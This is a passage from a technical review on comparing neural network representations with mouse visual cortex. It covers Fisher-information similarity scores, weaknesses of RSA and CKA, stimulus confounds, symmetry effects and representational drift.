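where the primes mean rates of change with orientation. Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani's matrix has no counterpart to the second term. A neuron whose average response stays constant while its variability rises would contribute nothing to their score, although a nonlinear readout could use it. Pooling also affects the first term, because it overstates the noise for some gratings and understates it for others.

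In *A Flow Matching Framework for Neural Representational Dissimilarity*, Ye and Wei (2026) tested more flexible models of the noise. They used six recordings of mouse visual cortex, each with 10,000 to 25,000 neurons and about 4,000 trials of static gratings, and reduced each population's responses to 200 dimensions. They fitted several models of how the responses are distributed at each orientation and scored each by the probability it gave to held-out trials. The model that didn't assume Gaussian noise did best in all six recordings.

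Their estimates of linear and full Fisher information both peaked near 90°, which they interpret as better discrimination of horizontal patterns. The agreement is reassuring in one respect, because the simpler noise model was enough to locate the orientation of highest sensitivity. But averaging over the grid would hide this peak.

### How small are the changes?

A centred difference on the Allen grid compares orientations 60° apart, frequencies two octaves apart and phases half a cycle apart. These are large changes for a mouse. Kafashan and colleagues estimated from V1 activity that an ideal observer would need an orientation difference of about 15° to be right 80% of the time. The behavioural studies they cite report thresholds between 6.6° and 40° in mice.

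The Allen result is therefore better described as a comparison of how populations separate fairly different gratings. This is still a legitimate measurement. Kafashan and colleagues extended linear Fisher information to directions 45° apart by using the difference between the mean responses instead of a slope. The S-RAS guarantee would hold for the particular steps measured, but not necessarily for smaller ones.

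*Dimensionality reduction of calcium-imaged neuronal population activity* uses V1 responses from three mice to 180 static gratings, with 12 orientations 15° apart and 15 spatial frequencies between 0.02 and 0.30 cycles per degree. The mice saw each grating 60 times. Researchers could use these data to test whether estimates of sensitivity to orientation and spatial frequency change when the gratings are more closely spaced, but not to repeat the search for matching areas, because all the neurons were in V1.

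### The same score between networks

The layer-matching test from the previous section shows how S-RAS performs when the correct answer is known. Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani trained ten copies of the network, each with eight layers to match, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories.

This test made small changes to the pixels of 1,024 photographs, and the matrices were unweighted because the networks had no noise. S-RAS found the right layer 71.7% of the time with changes in 16 random directions and 84.7% with 1,024. Its accuracy was higher when the changes followed the directions in which the photographs varied most, at 77.5% with 16 directions and 93.8% with 1,024. CKA reached 94.4%.

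S-RAS came close to CKA but did not beat it, and it came close only with a suitable choice of image changes. Its similarity scores did fall more sharply than CKA's between layers that were far apart. Matching layers is also much easier than matching cortical areas, because the network copies shared a design and training data, every unit was available, and the responses had no noise.

Other tests looked for image changes that affect one group of networks more than another. In one, Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani used average sensitivities to find small, smooth image distortions that should separate two network designs. They then measured how much these distortions reduced each network's preference for the correct category, using images and networks that were not used to find the distortions. The gap between the two groups was 1.10, compared with 0.43 for distortions picked from random candidates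 by the same criterion. This shows that average sensitivities can predict a difference in behaviour between groups of networks. The work did not include a similar test between networks and mice.

### What it would take to score a network against cortex

As explained in the previous section, a direct comparison would first need the same 120 gratings and slopes computed from the same finite differences for both systems.

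It would also need a noise model, because a standard network gives the same output every time. Without noise, the network's Fisher matrix is infinite in every direction to which it responds. The simplest solution is to give every unit independent noise of equal size, but someone has to choose the size. If a network and a mouse area have identical Fisher matrices at one noise level, halving the standard deviation of the network's noise multiplies its matrix by 4 and lowers the S-RAS from 1 to 0.25, even though the network itself hasn't changed. Removing the matrices' overall scale would avoid this problem, but for mouse areas most of the accuracy in finding the nearest match depended on that scale.

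Duong and colleagues demonstrate a less arbitrary kind of noise. They added noise to the input images and let it spread through the network, so units that shared inputs also shared noise. An analyst would still have to choose the noise level, but could set it from one measurement, such as the reliability of V1, and keep it fixed for every other area. They also propose a distance that compares the means and covariances of two noisy systems without using slopes. They used it to compare mice with other mice and networks with other networks, but not mice with networks.

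Researchers could also fit the network to the recorded neurons, use the slopes of its predicted responses, and combine them with the mouse's noise covariance. The network and the mouse would then have the same noise and the same number of neurons. But accurate predictions don't guarantee accurate slopes. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) reports that imperceptible changes to an image greatly alter the predictions of most current network models of the brain, even when the models predict responses to ordinary images well. *A multi-scale information geometry reveals the structure of mutual information* (2026) found a related problem in models of macaque V1 and V4. The models' Fisher information could depend on features that the recordings barely constrained, and only less flexible models gave meaningful results. Fitting to gratings and testing the slopes on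 gratings left out of the fit would reduce this risk.

Finally, the populations would have to match in size. It is easy to sample 60 units at a time from a layer, as Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani did with cells. But if the units have independent noise, the network's information grows in proportion to the number of units, while V1's grows more slowly. A network that matches V1 at 60 neurons would then have more information than V1 at 300, and the gap would be wider at 3,000, so the comparison should cover several population sizes.

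Even with all this in place, labeling a layer by its closest area would be unreliable. When real recordings were compared with others from the same survey, they matched the wrong area more than half the time. A more informative test would use S-RAS to score the layer against many recordings of one area, then compare those scores with the scores between recordings of that area from different mice.

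## Can two systems score as alike yet work differently?

RSA, CKA and Procrustes distance all summarise how a population's responses differ between stimuli. Many arrangements of neurons can produce the same differences, so two systems can score as nearly identical even when their individual units respond differently. Scores can also be high because of the choice of stimuli, because a few responses dominate, or because weights were fitted to match the model to the data.

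### Regrouping the units of a digit classifier

The clearest demonstration comes from *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, in which researchers deliberately reorganised a network's units and checked whether the usual scores changed. They trained small convolutional networks on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and studied the 800 units that feed the output. Baseline networks learned only to name the digit. The others also had to reduce a second quantity, the clustering loss:

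$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{digit}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{cluster}}.$$

To compute the clustering loss, the program lists each unit's responses to a batch of images and finds the digit that excites the unit most. The loss is low when units with the same preferred digit respond alike and units with different preferred digits do not. A large λ therefore makes each unit respond mainly to one digit, whereas baseline units respond in a graded way to several.

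The main comparison used λ = 10 and 20 random starts. The first four rows give each group's similarity to baseline networks:

| Measure | Baseline | Clustered |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Procrustes (as a similarity) | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Gromov–Wasserstein similarity of encoding manifolds | 0.958 | 0.502 |
| Attribution entropy | 5.92 | 5.76 |
| Attribution overlap between digits | 0.463 | 0.407 |
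| Accuracy on heavily blurred digits | 31.8% | 28.2% |

The differences in RSA, CKA and Procrustes are not statistically significant, but all the other differences are. Attribution measures how much each unit contributes to the network's output for a digit. Its entropy is higher when the contributions are spread across more units. The baseline value corresponds to an even split among about 370 units, and the clustered value to an even split among about 315. The lower overlap means that the outputs for different digits came from more separate sets of units.

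The evidence from blur is weaker. The difference is significant only when the researchers average the three heaviest levels of blur, not at any one of them. Even on sharp images, the clustered networks were slightly less accurate (98.3% against 98.6%).

The usual scores did eventually fall as clustering got stronger. At λ = 50, CKA with the baseline was 0.94 and RSA was 0.90, while Gromov–Wasserstein similarity was 0.28. The clustering loss also sharpened the units' tuning and changed the connections between them, so the experiment doesn't isolate which change altered the attributions. Still, the results show that a network can change a good deal internally without a noticeable change in CKA.

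### Comparing two maps of neurons

The neurons in two encoding manifolds don't come in known pairs. The Gromov–Wasserstein distance therefore compares these maps by searching for the matching that best preserves the distances between neurons *within* each one:

$$\mathrm{GW}(X,Y) = \sqrt{\min_{\pi} \sum_{i,i',j,j'} \left| C^X_{ii'} - C^Y_{jj'} \right|^2 \pi_{ij}\,\pi_{i'j'}}.$$

Here *C*ˣ contains the distances between neurons in the first map and *C*ʸ those in the second. The matching π gives the share of neuron *i* that is matched to neuron *j*. Shares are necessary because the two maps can contain different numbers of neurons.

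Suppose the reference map has three neurons evenly spaced along a line, at 0, 1 and 2, while a second map has two neurons at 0 and one at 2. The best matching pairs the ends of the two maps and places the reference map's middle neuron with the cluster at 0. Two of the three distances between neurons then differ by 1 between the maps, and the Gromov–Wasserstein distance is √(4/9), or 0.67. To convert this to a similarity, the researchers divide it by the distance between the reference map and a map with all its neurons at one point, which is 1.15 here. They then subtract the result from 1, which gives a similarity of 0.42.

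Gromov–Wasserstein similarity depends only on the shape of the map. A population with clusters for ten digits and one with clusters for ten kinds of clothing could match perfectly, so a high score doesn't establish a shared mechanism either. The researchers have not yet validated the measure on a comparison between a model and a brain. They did find that the retina's map stayed clustered and V1's stayed continuous when they varied the number of components and neurons used to build the maps.

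### Small subsets of retina and cortex

The same study tested whether a subset of a biological population could reproduce the full population's scores. It used recordings of 1,139 retinal and 630 V1 neurons from mice, along with the pooled Allen responses to drifting gratings and a movie in V1, LM, RL, AM and PM.

The most informative neurons, about 5% of the population, were enough to bring every measure close to its ceiling. For RSA and CKA, a random 5% was usually enough. But the 5% that contributed least to the population's strongest direction of variation scored much lower.

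The researchers then chose about 100 neurons in two different ways. Spread subsets had 50 starting points far apart on the encoding manifold, each with one neighbour. Clustered subsets had only 10 starting points, each with nine neighbours, and so left large parts of the map empty. The table compares each subset with its full population, with the spread subset first:

| Recording | RSA | CKA | Nearest-neighbour accuracy |
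|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | 0.89, 0.95 | 0.97, 0.98 | 0.98, 0.99 |
| V1 | 0.91, 0.93 | 0.92, 0.93 | 0.87, 0.88 |
| Allen V1 | 0.88, 0.88 | 0.92, 0.93 | 0.80, 0.20 |
| Allen LM | 0.73, 0.79 | 0.89, 0.90 | 0.40, 0.00 |
| Allen RL | 0.78, 0.77 | 0.89, 0.91 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Allen AM | 0.79, 0.83 | 0.87, 0.90 | 0.87, 1.00 |
| Allen PM | 0.81, 0.87 | 0.90, 0.91 | 0.20, 0.00 |

The Allen rows are for drifting gratings. With the movie, RSA and CKA were at least 0.96 for both kinds of subset in every area. Gromov–Wasserstein similarity was higher for the spread subsets in every setting.

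Nearest-neighbour accuracy is the exception. It measures how often the most common stimulus label among the five responses closest to a given response is correct, and in Allen V1 it fell from 0.80 to 0.20. However, each figure averages only five runs, and the reported spreads are consistent with every run scoring either 0 or 1. If so, the difference is four successes out of five against one out of five, which could easily be chance. In AM, the clustered subsets did better.

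The CKA scores are also inflated. With 40 gratings, uncorrected CKA between 100 neurons and a pooled area of about 1,800 would be about 0.84 even if every response were independent noise. Each subset is also part of the population it is compared with, which raises all the scores. These problems affect spread and clustered subsets equally, so the comparison between them still holds. This implies that a network layer could score as a good match to V1 while lacking counterparts for whole regions of V1's encoding manifold.

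### Similarity that comes from the stimuli

Two images with similar pixels usually evoke similar activity in the early layers of any network, whatever it has learned. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) showed in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* that this can make similarity scores misleading. They made two scrambled copies of an 18-layer image network by adding strong random noise to its weights, then compared the copies' first layers on 20 photographs. CKA was 0.99 between the copies but only 0.95 between the original network and a version trained further on similar photographs, although the second pair should have much more in common. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, likewise found high CKA between the early layers of a properly trained network, an untrained one and one trained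 on random labels, even though the filters in those layers looked very different.

Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, attribute such misleading scores to features that vary together across the chosen stimuli. In their simplest example, each stimulus is a point on a plane. One system's responses depend on the distance between points, and the other's depend on the angle between them, measured from the origin. When the points cluster around (1, 8) and (8, 1), the clusters are far apart in both distance and angle, so the two systems score as alike. When the points cluster around (1, 1) and (8, 8), the clusters are far apart but lie in the same direction from the origin, and the similarity largely disappears.

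They then created the same confound using recordings from macaque inferotemporal cortex. They measured how far apart the cortical responses to eight categories of object were, then added a small white patch to every picture. The patch's position depended on the object's category, and the distances between the eight positions followed the distances in the cortex. A network trained on these pictures learned to use only the patch, and its accuracy fell to about chance when the patch was removed. Yet its RSA score with the cortex matched that of a network trained normally on photographs.

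A second result needed less deliberate engineering. Dujmović and colleagues placed single pixels according to the hierarchy of the categories, without using the neural data. Pixels for animate things were near one another, and those for faces were closer together than those for bodies. The resulting network matched human inferotemporal cortex as well as a normally trained one did. Any feature that follows the same hierarchy, such as colour or texture, could therefore produce a similar match. They stress that they haven't shown that this caused any published result.

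### The same problem with gratings

With gratings, nearly any system that is sensitive to orientation has a similar pattern of distances. Take the six Allen orientations at one frequency and phase, and a population of six neurons with one preferring each orientation. Each neuron responds with 1 to its preferred orientation, 0.5 to the two neighbouring ones and 0 to the rest. Now compare it with a computer program that finds the angle of the stripes from the image's frequency spectrum and outputs two numbers, cos 2θ and sin 2θ. The squared distances between responses are:

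| Difference in orientation | Six neurons | Program |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 1 | 1 |
| 60° | 2.5 | 3 |
| 90° | 3 | 4 |

The pairwise dissimilarities are in the same order in both systems, so rank-based RSA gives a perfect score of 1. CKA is 0.99. The program contains nothing like a receptive field, but its responses change steadily with angle, which is enough to score high on both measures.

Spatial frequency behaves similarly, since most systems respond more differently to gratings two octaves apart than to gratings one octave apart. Two systems can still differ in how much phase matters and in whether a 30° change in orientation matters more than a one-octave change in frequency. A moderately high RSA score on the full set of 120 gratings may therefore mean only that both systems' responses vary smoothly with orientation and frequency. Shuffling the rows doesn't test for this, because it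 removes every effect of the stimuli, including the smooth variation.

Cui and colleagues' remedy of subtracting pixel similarity would also help little with gratings. Two full-screen gratings with different orientations have a pixel correlation near zero, whether their orientations differ by 30° or 90° (the coarsest gratings are a partial exception). Pixel similarity therefore captures the effect of phase but almost none of the smooth change with orientation. A bank of simple oriented filters would be a better baseline.

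### When a few responses dominate CKA

CKA gives extra weight to the directions in which responses vary most. Davari and colleagues worked out what happens if one system is an exact copy of another except that the responses to some stimuli have all moved the same distance in one direction. As that distance grows, CKA approaches

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\;\frac{\lVert \bar{x}_S \rVert^2}{\overline{\lVert x \rVert^2}}\;\sqrt{D}.$$

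Here ρ is the proportion of stimuli in the smaller of the two groups, moved or unmoved. The fraction after it is the squared length of that group's average response divided by the average squared length of all responses, after centring. *D* is the effective number of dimensions. Suppose *D* is 20 and the response to one of the 120 gratings moves, starting from a typical size. CKA then falls from 1 towards 0.04, although the other 119 responses keep the same arrangement.

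Such a shift doesn't affect a downstream readout whose weights are at right angles to it. Davari and colleagues demonstrated this on the last hidden layer of a network that classifies small photographs. They moved the responses to one category in a direction that didn't cross any boundaries between categories. CKA between the original and shifted responses fell to almost 0, while the same linear classifier remained more than 90% accurate on both.

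The same weakness can make different systems look alike. Suppose two populations share one direction of variation that accounts for a third of the variance in each. The rest is spread evenly over 20 other directions that have nothing in common between the populations. CKA is still 0.83, because it squares the variances before comparing them. With gratings, the shared direction could be as simple as weak responses to the finest stripes, which the mouse can barely resolve and a network given small images may also blur.

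Davari and colleagues also trained a network to change the CKA scores between its own layers while keeping its outputs the same. They could make all the layers score as alike, or make the table of scores form a picture of a Christmas tree, while accuracy stayed above 85%, compared with 85.9% originally. One altered network they examined had shifted its representations of a group of images from a single category, much as in the theorem. They note that such shifts may never arise in many applications, and they advise using several measures instead of abandoning CKA.

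### What fitted weights can hide

When regression is used to compare a network with recordings, the fitted weights stretch some directions of a layer's activity and shrink others. The score therefore describes an adjusted version of the layer, and quite different networks can become hard to tell apart after each has been adjusted to the same data.

Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, measured how often fitting networks to data before comparing them identifies the wrong network. They fitted each of 20 vision networks to 4.5 million human judgements about which of three pictures was the odd one out. They then used one fitted network to generate artificial judgements, as variable as people's, and fitted all 20 networks to these from scratch. The network that generated the judgements should have predicted new ones best. It did so less than 80% of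 the time, even with millions of judgements. Guessing would succeed 5% of the time, so the method is informative, but its errors consistently favoured some networks over others. Avitan and Golan attribute the errors mainly to the way fitting changes the distances between pictures in a network's representation.

Real recordings can't provide this kind of check, because nobody knows the correct model. Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, therefore also used networks in place of the brain, this time without noise. They tested whether regression could identify the design of a target network when the same design, trained from another random start, was among the candidates. It usually could, but for several layers of ResNet18, VGG11 and CORnet-S, a different design scored highest. For some layers of ResNet18, that design was CORnet-S, which has recurrent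 connections that ResNet18 lacks. A researcher who treated the target as a brain would have concluded that it contained feedback loops. CKA scored the correct design highest every time, although some wrong ones came close.

### What the scores are still good for

CKA and Procrustes distance still measure how similarly linear readouts behave, and a readout that only needs to recognise a 7 works about equally well whether the units are specialists or generalists. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* makes this point and adds that the measures were not designed to detect shared circuits. Dujmović and colleagues likewise criticise the conclusions people draw from RSA, not RSA itself.

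The scores can also be reliable for the questions they suit. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* tested RSA on simulated networks and on resampled calcium-imaging and brain-scan data, and found that its conclusions generalised correctly to new subjects and stimuli. According to Avitan and Golan, RSA without fitted weights could correctly distinguish cortical areas in that work.

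A model may be useful even if it works quite differently from the brain. Avitan and Golan give the example of brain–computer interfaces, where accurate prediction is what matters.

The defence is weaker for claims about explanation. Grujičić (2024) argues in *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition* that RSA leaves open whether a network describes the mechanism the brain uses. A readout is also guaranteed to behave similarly only on the stimuli tested. For example, the patch-reading network looked similar to macaque cortex until Dujmović and colleagues removed the patch.

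### Ruling out a false match

The easiest safeguard is to score control models that should not match. Cui and colleagues compared 50 pairs of trained networks with pairs of scrambled ones, and counted a trained pair as similar only if it scored above the range for scrambled pairs. In the third of eight blocks of layers, every trained pair met this test under ordinary CKA with one kind of scrambling, but none did with another, so one control may not be enough. For mouse gratings, sensible controls include an untrained copy of the network, a bank of oriented filters and a model that receives only the grating's coordinates.

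A partial correlation goes further by removing the similarity that a control model already explains. If *r*ₘₙ is the RSA score between mouse and network, and *r*ₘ꜀ and *r*ₙ꜀ are their scores with the control, the partial correlation is

$$\frac{r_{mn} - r_{mc}\,r_{nc}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{mc}^2)(1-r_{nc}^2)}}.$$

If mouse and network correlate at 0.5, and each correlates with the oriented filters at 0.7, the partial correlation between mouse and network is 0.02, so the filters account for nearly all the apparent agreement. Cui and colleagues' correction works on the same principle. It lowered CKA from 0.99 to 0.43 between the scrambled first layers, but only from 0.95 to 0.72 between the related networks, so the related networks now scored higher, as expected. In the fourth block, the corrected score identified all 50 trained pairs, while ordinary CKA identified at most 28%. In the last four blocks,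 neither version identified more than 4%.

The correction can remove only the confounds the analyst thinks of, and Dujmović and colleagues warn that the confound is usually unknown when the stimuli are photographs. The correction can also remove real similarity between the network and V1, because oriented filters may be a fair description of what many V1 neurons do.

Researchers can also design stimuli for which the candidate models make different predictions. Ono, Yamashita and colleagues (2026), in *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models*, fitted 80 networks from 15 families to brain scans of eight people viewing photographs. For each family, they generated images that looked different from a target photograph but left that family's predicted responses almost unchanged. On a scale where 1 is the typical difference between predicted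 responses to two unrelated photographs, the change averaged 0.09 for the family used to generate the image and 0.41 for the others. Models fitted to the same brain data thus differed in which image changes affected their predictions. Scanning the participants while they view these images would show which family is closer to the brain, but nobody has done this yet.

Causal tests come closest to showing whether two systems work alike, because researchers change part of a system and observe what happens. With two networks, they can connect the early layers of one to the later layers of the other through a small fitted layer and see whether the combination still works. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) reports that CKA can differ considerably from the similarity measured this way. Researchers can also delete units. *Similarity of Neural Network Models*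 (2023), a survey, describes an experiment in which CKA and Procrustes tracked the resulting changes in behaviour better than CCA measures did, though no measure was best in every test it reviews.

Deleting units from a network has a close counterpart in the mouse, although nobody can attach a mouse's V1 to a network's later layers. An experimenter could silence the V1 neurons that prefer vertical stripes, remove the network units with the same preference, and compare how well each system then distinguishes gratings at every orientation. If the network relies on specialized units and the cortex spreads the information across more neurons, the network should mainly lose its ability to distinguish near-vertical gratings, while the mouse's losses should be smaller and extend to other orientations.

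## Can two systems work alike yet score as different?

Two populations can do the same job equally well and still score as different, because RSA and CKA depend on details of tuning that may not matter for the job. This can happen even with noiseless data if the populations divide up the orientations in the same way but start from different angles. In recordings, it can also happen because neurons' responses change over days, the animal's state changes, or calcium imaging and electrodes measure activity in the same area differently.

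### Four neurons around a circle

*Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) begins with stimuli that lie on a circle, such as grating orientations. A grating returns to its original orientation after a 180° turn, so a quarter of the circle is 45° of orientation.

Four neurons have preferred positions on the circle of φ, φ + 90°, φ + 180° and φ + 270°. Here φ is the offset of the whole set of neurons, not the phase of a grating. Each neuron's response is the cosine of the angle between the stimulus and its preferred position, with negative values replaced by zero. For test stimuli at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, and an offset between 0° and 90°, the response matrix and the table of similarities between stimuli (before centring) are

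$$X = \begin{pmatrix} \cos\varphi & 0 & 0 & \sin\varphi\\ \sin\varphi & \cos\varphi & 0 & 0\\ 0 & \sin\varphi & \cos\varphi & 0\\ 0 & 0 & \sin\varphi & \cos\varphi \end{pmatrix}, \qquad XX^\top = I + \rho \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0 & 1\\ 1 & 0 & 1 & 0\\ 0 & 1 & 0 & 1\\ 1 & 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Here ρ = sin φ cos φ, and *I* has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so each response has a similarity of 1 to itself, ρ to the responses a quarter-turn away, and 0 to the opposite one.

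At an offset of 0°, each stimulus drives a single neuron, so neighbouring stimuli have a similarity of 0. At an offset of 45°, the stimulus at 0° drives the neurons at 45° and 315°, and the stimulus at 90° drives the neurons at 45° and 135°, each with a response of 0.71. Both stimuli drive the neuron at 45°, so their similarity is 0.71 × 0.71, or 0.5. The CKA between the two versions is √(2/3), or 0.82.

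A downstream decoder can recover the stimulus exactly at either offset. It assigns each neuron an arrow pointing to its preferred position, scales the arrow by the neuron's response and adds up the arrows. At an offset of 45°, the stimulus at 0° produces two arrows of length 0.71, one on each side of 0°, which add up to an arrow of length 1 pointing at 0°. But the decoder's weights have to change to match the neurons' new preferred positions, because with the old weights its answer would be wrong by 45°.

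Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth prove a more general version. If all positions on the circle are equally common and equally important, rotating any population's tuning around the circle doesn't change its best performance. This holds with noise too, as long as the noise depends on the stimulus only through the neurons' mean responses, as in the standard model where spike counts vary more when the mean is higher.

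### When the similarities would stay the same

Let *h*(*x*) be the population's response to the stimulus at position *x*. Turning the tuning by an angle α leaves every similarity unchanged if, and only if, there is a rotation or reflection *O* of the space of responses such that

$$h(x-\alpha) = O_\alpha\, h(x) \quad \text{for every } x.$$

The same *O* has to work for all stimuli. No such *O* exists for the four neurons, because a rotation preserves the angles between responses. The responses to the stimuli at 0° and 90° are at right angles when the offset is 0°, but 60° apart when the offset is 45°.

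The cut-off at zero causes this. If the four neurons could have negative responses, the similarity between two stimuli would be twice the cosine of the angle between them at any offset. The program in the previous section that outputs cos 2θ and sin 2θ also meets the condition. Real firing rates can't be negative, and many network layers replace negative values with zero, so neither is likely to meet the condition exactly.

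The choice of test stimuli can hide the effect. With the four stimuli above, rank-based RSA gives a score of 1 for any two offsets strictly between 0° and 90°, because neighbouring stimuli are always closer together than opposite ones. With eight stimuli 45° apart, the RSA score between offsets of 0° and 45° is 0.72.

The four phases in the Allen protocol are also a quarter-turn apart on a circle. Four V1 neurons would produce exactly these matrices if they preferred the same orientation and spatial frequency, had preferred phases a quarter-cycle apart, and responded as the rectified cosine above. Shifting all four receptive fields sideways by an eighth of a cycle would raise the similarity between adjacent phases from 0 to 0.5, although the neurons would encode phase just as well.

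### More neurons and narrower tuning

The effect shrinks quickly as neurons are added, provided that their tuning stays equally wide. For *n* evenly spaced neurons that each respond over half the circle, where *n* is a multiple of four, the similarity between stimuli a quarter-turn apart varies with the offset over a range of

$$\Delta = \frac{2}{n}\tan\frac{\pi}{n},$$

as a fraction of a response's similarity to itself. This is 0.5 for 4 neurons, 0.10 for 8, 0.025 for 16 and 0.0017 for 60. With many neurons, turning the tuning removes some from the group that responds to both stimuli and brings in others, so the total hardly changes.

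How much the similarity between stimuli varies depends roughly on how many neurons respond to each stimulus. Each of the four neurons covers half the circle, so at most two respond to any stimulus. With sixty neurons that each cover 12°, two also respond to each stimulus, and the similarity between stimuli 6° apart again ranges from 0 to 0.5.

Training can leave a network with few distinct neurons even when it starts with more. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth trained small networks with 15 hidden neurons to reproduce points on a plane. When they updated the weights after every example, randomness in training pulled the neurons into four groups with shared preferences. When they used larger batches and penalised total activity, all but four neurons fell silent. In both cases, the similarities depended on the offset as strongly as with four neurons, because silent neurons and neurons that duplicate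 another's preference don't fill the gaps between preferences.

The penalty on activity doesn't favour any offset if all positions are equally common, but it can favour one if training uses only a few positions. With just the four test stimuli, total activity per stimulus is cos φ + sin φ, which is lowest when each neuron's preferred stimulus exactly matches one of the four.

### A thousand autoencoders

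To test the effect on images, Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth trained 1,000 autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input after passing it through a hidden layer. The inputs were 180 rotated copies of one handwritten Japanese character. The networks differed only in their random starting weights and the randomness of training. Most hidden units that remained active responded to a limited range of angles, and together they covered the circle roughly evenly.

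The main analysis used the networks that ended up with 15 active units. The pattern of 15 evenly spaced units repeats every 24°, so the offsets of two such networks can differ by at most 12°. The researchers estimated each network's offset from the positions of its tuning curves and then compared the networks in pairs. CKA fell as the difference in offset grew (correlation −0.91), but reconstruction error had no clear relationship with the offset (0.03).

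The correlation of −0.91 measures how consistently CKA fell, not how far it fell. It also depends on scaling every response to the same length before computing CKA. Without the scaling, the correlation was −0.56. Unequal response strengths also cause variation between networks, and the scaling removes some of it.

They also passed rotated copies of the character through three standard pretrained image networks, including ResNet-18 and DINOv2. Shifting the starting angle changed CKA there too, which they present only as evidence that the effect can occur in such networks. A network trained to recognise objects may perform better if it treats an upright character differently from a sideways one, so its shifted versions need not be equally useful.

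### How much of this applies to V1?

The offset has a negligible effect on a large population with evenly spread preferences. The effect would be tiny even for 60 neurons with wide tuning and evenly spaced preferences. Siegle and colleagues typically recorded about that many neurons per area in one electrode session.

Random sampling matters far more. If those 60 neurons had random preferences, the similarity between stimuli a quarter-turn apart would average about 0.32 and vary between samples with a standard deviation of about 0.07. Pooling 1,800 neurons would reduce that standard deviation to about 0.01.

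If the whole area has uneven preferences, though, recording more neurons doesn't help. Suppose four times as many neurons prefer 0° or 90° as prefer 45° or 135°, and each responds as 1 + cos 2(θ − θ₀), where θ₀ is its preferred orientation. Rotating every preference by 45° gives a population that favours the diagonals instead. CKA between the two populations on the six Allen orientations is only 0.47, however many neurons they contain. Yet they would do equally well on a task that uses all orientations equally often and weights all errors equally.

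An animal's tasks may depend on some orientations more than others. If a mouse has to detect small tilts away from horizontal, a population that discriminates best near horizontal suits the task better than one that discriminates best near a diagonal. A low CKA score between the two populations would then reflect a difference that matters to the animal. Ye and Wei's estimates of discrimination in mouse V1 peaked at horizontal patterns.

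Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth also caution that their result covers only tasks that respect the symmetry. They call the dependence on offset a confound but don't argue against using similarity tables, since a researcher may want to distinguish neurons that each respond to one stimulus from neurons that respond to mixtures. They also expect the number of neurons needed to suppress the effect to grow exponentially with the number of stimulus dimensions. If 16 neurons were enough for orientation, covering both orientation and phase equally densely would take 256.

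They do not offer a general remedy either. They show that Cui and colleagues' correction for pixel similarity does not remove the dependence, and suggest that comparisons based on sensitivity matrices might help when the stimulus distribution is fully known. With gratings, a simple check is to show the network the whole set turned by various angles while leaving the mouse's response matrix unchanged. If the score is much higher at some angle other than zero, the two systems differ at least partly in which orientations they favour.

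### Drift over minutes and days

A mouse's responses to the same stimulus also change over time. In *representational drift*, unlike ordinary trial-to-trial noise, the responses become steadily less similar as more time passes. Deitch, Rubin and Ziv (2021), in *Representational drift in the mouse visual cortex*, found drift in all six cortical areas of the Allen surveys. Population responses to the same moment in a movie became less similar over minutes within a session and over days between sessions. Both the neurons' overall firing rates and their tuning to particular moments changed.

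With drifting gratings, the neurons' overall activity still changed over tens of minutes, but in most areas their tuning curves showed no significant change.

Marks and Goard (2021), in *Stimulus-dependent representational drift in primary visual cortex*, compared the two kinds of stimulus directly. They imaged the same V1 neurons in 12 mice about once a week for five to seven weeks. Their drift index compares *w*, the correlation between a neuron's responses within a session, with *b*, the correlation between sessions:

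$$\mathrm{RDI} = \frac{w-b}{w+b}.$$

A neuron with correlations of 0.6 within a session and 0.3 between sessions scores 0.33 on the index, while a perfectly stable neuron scores 0. The index was higher for the movie than for drifting gratings in every later session, even among neurons that responded to both. It stayed higher when Marks and Goard cut the movie into two-second pieces separated by grey screens, so the difference was not caused by the movie playing continuously. The difference varied in size between mice and was small or absent in a few.

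After four to six weeks, 96% of the tuned neurons had a preferred orientation within one step of their original one. With 12 gratings in the sequence, a step is at least 15°, so smaller shifts are still possible. *Sensory experience steers representational drift in mouse visual cortex* reports that preferred orientation does drift over days. Drift therefore probably affects scores based on gratings less than scores based on movies, but it can still affect both.

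Drift in individual neurons doesn't necessarily lower an RSA or CKA score. Deitch and colleagues correlated the population's responses at every pair of moments in the movie, which gives a table much like the one used in RSA. The table remained stable over days while the responses drifted, probably because each similarity sums over many neurons, so one neuron's loss can offset another's gain. Consistent with this, the table became more stable as the researchers included more cells. However, they had pooled cells from many mice, and the few dozen neurons in a typical single recording would give a less stable table. Drift can also lower a regression score if the analyst fits the weights to a neuron on one day and tests them on another.

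### Running, arousal and gaze

Some apparent drift may come from changes in the animal's state. Sadeh and Clopath (2022), in *Contribution of behavioural variability to representational drift*, reanalysed the Allen electrode recordings, comparing responses to two blocks of the same movie shown more than an hour apart. Population responses differed most in mice whose pupil size, a sign of arousal, had changed most. In mice whose behaviour changed little, responses stayed fairly similar. The relationship was weaker in recordings with longer blocks, where behaviour also had more time to change within a block.

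Deitch and colleagues had argued that arousal can't explain the drift, because the drift remained when they dropped the first few repeats of the movie, during which running and pupil size fell. Their study and Sadeh and Clopath's conflict most over changes within a session. Sadeh and Clopath's analysis covered only hours. The case for real drift is stronger over days, since running and pupil size were similar across the imaging sessions. *The geometry of representational drift in natural and artificial neural networks* also reproduced several of Deitch and colleagues' results over days in V1.

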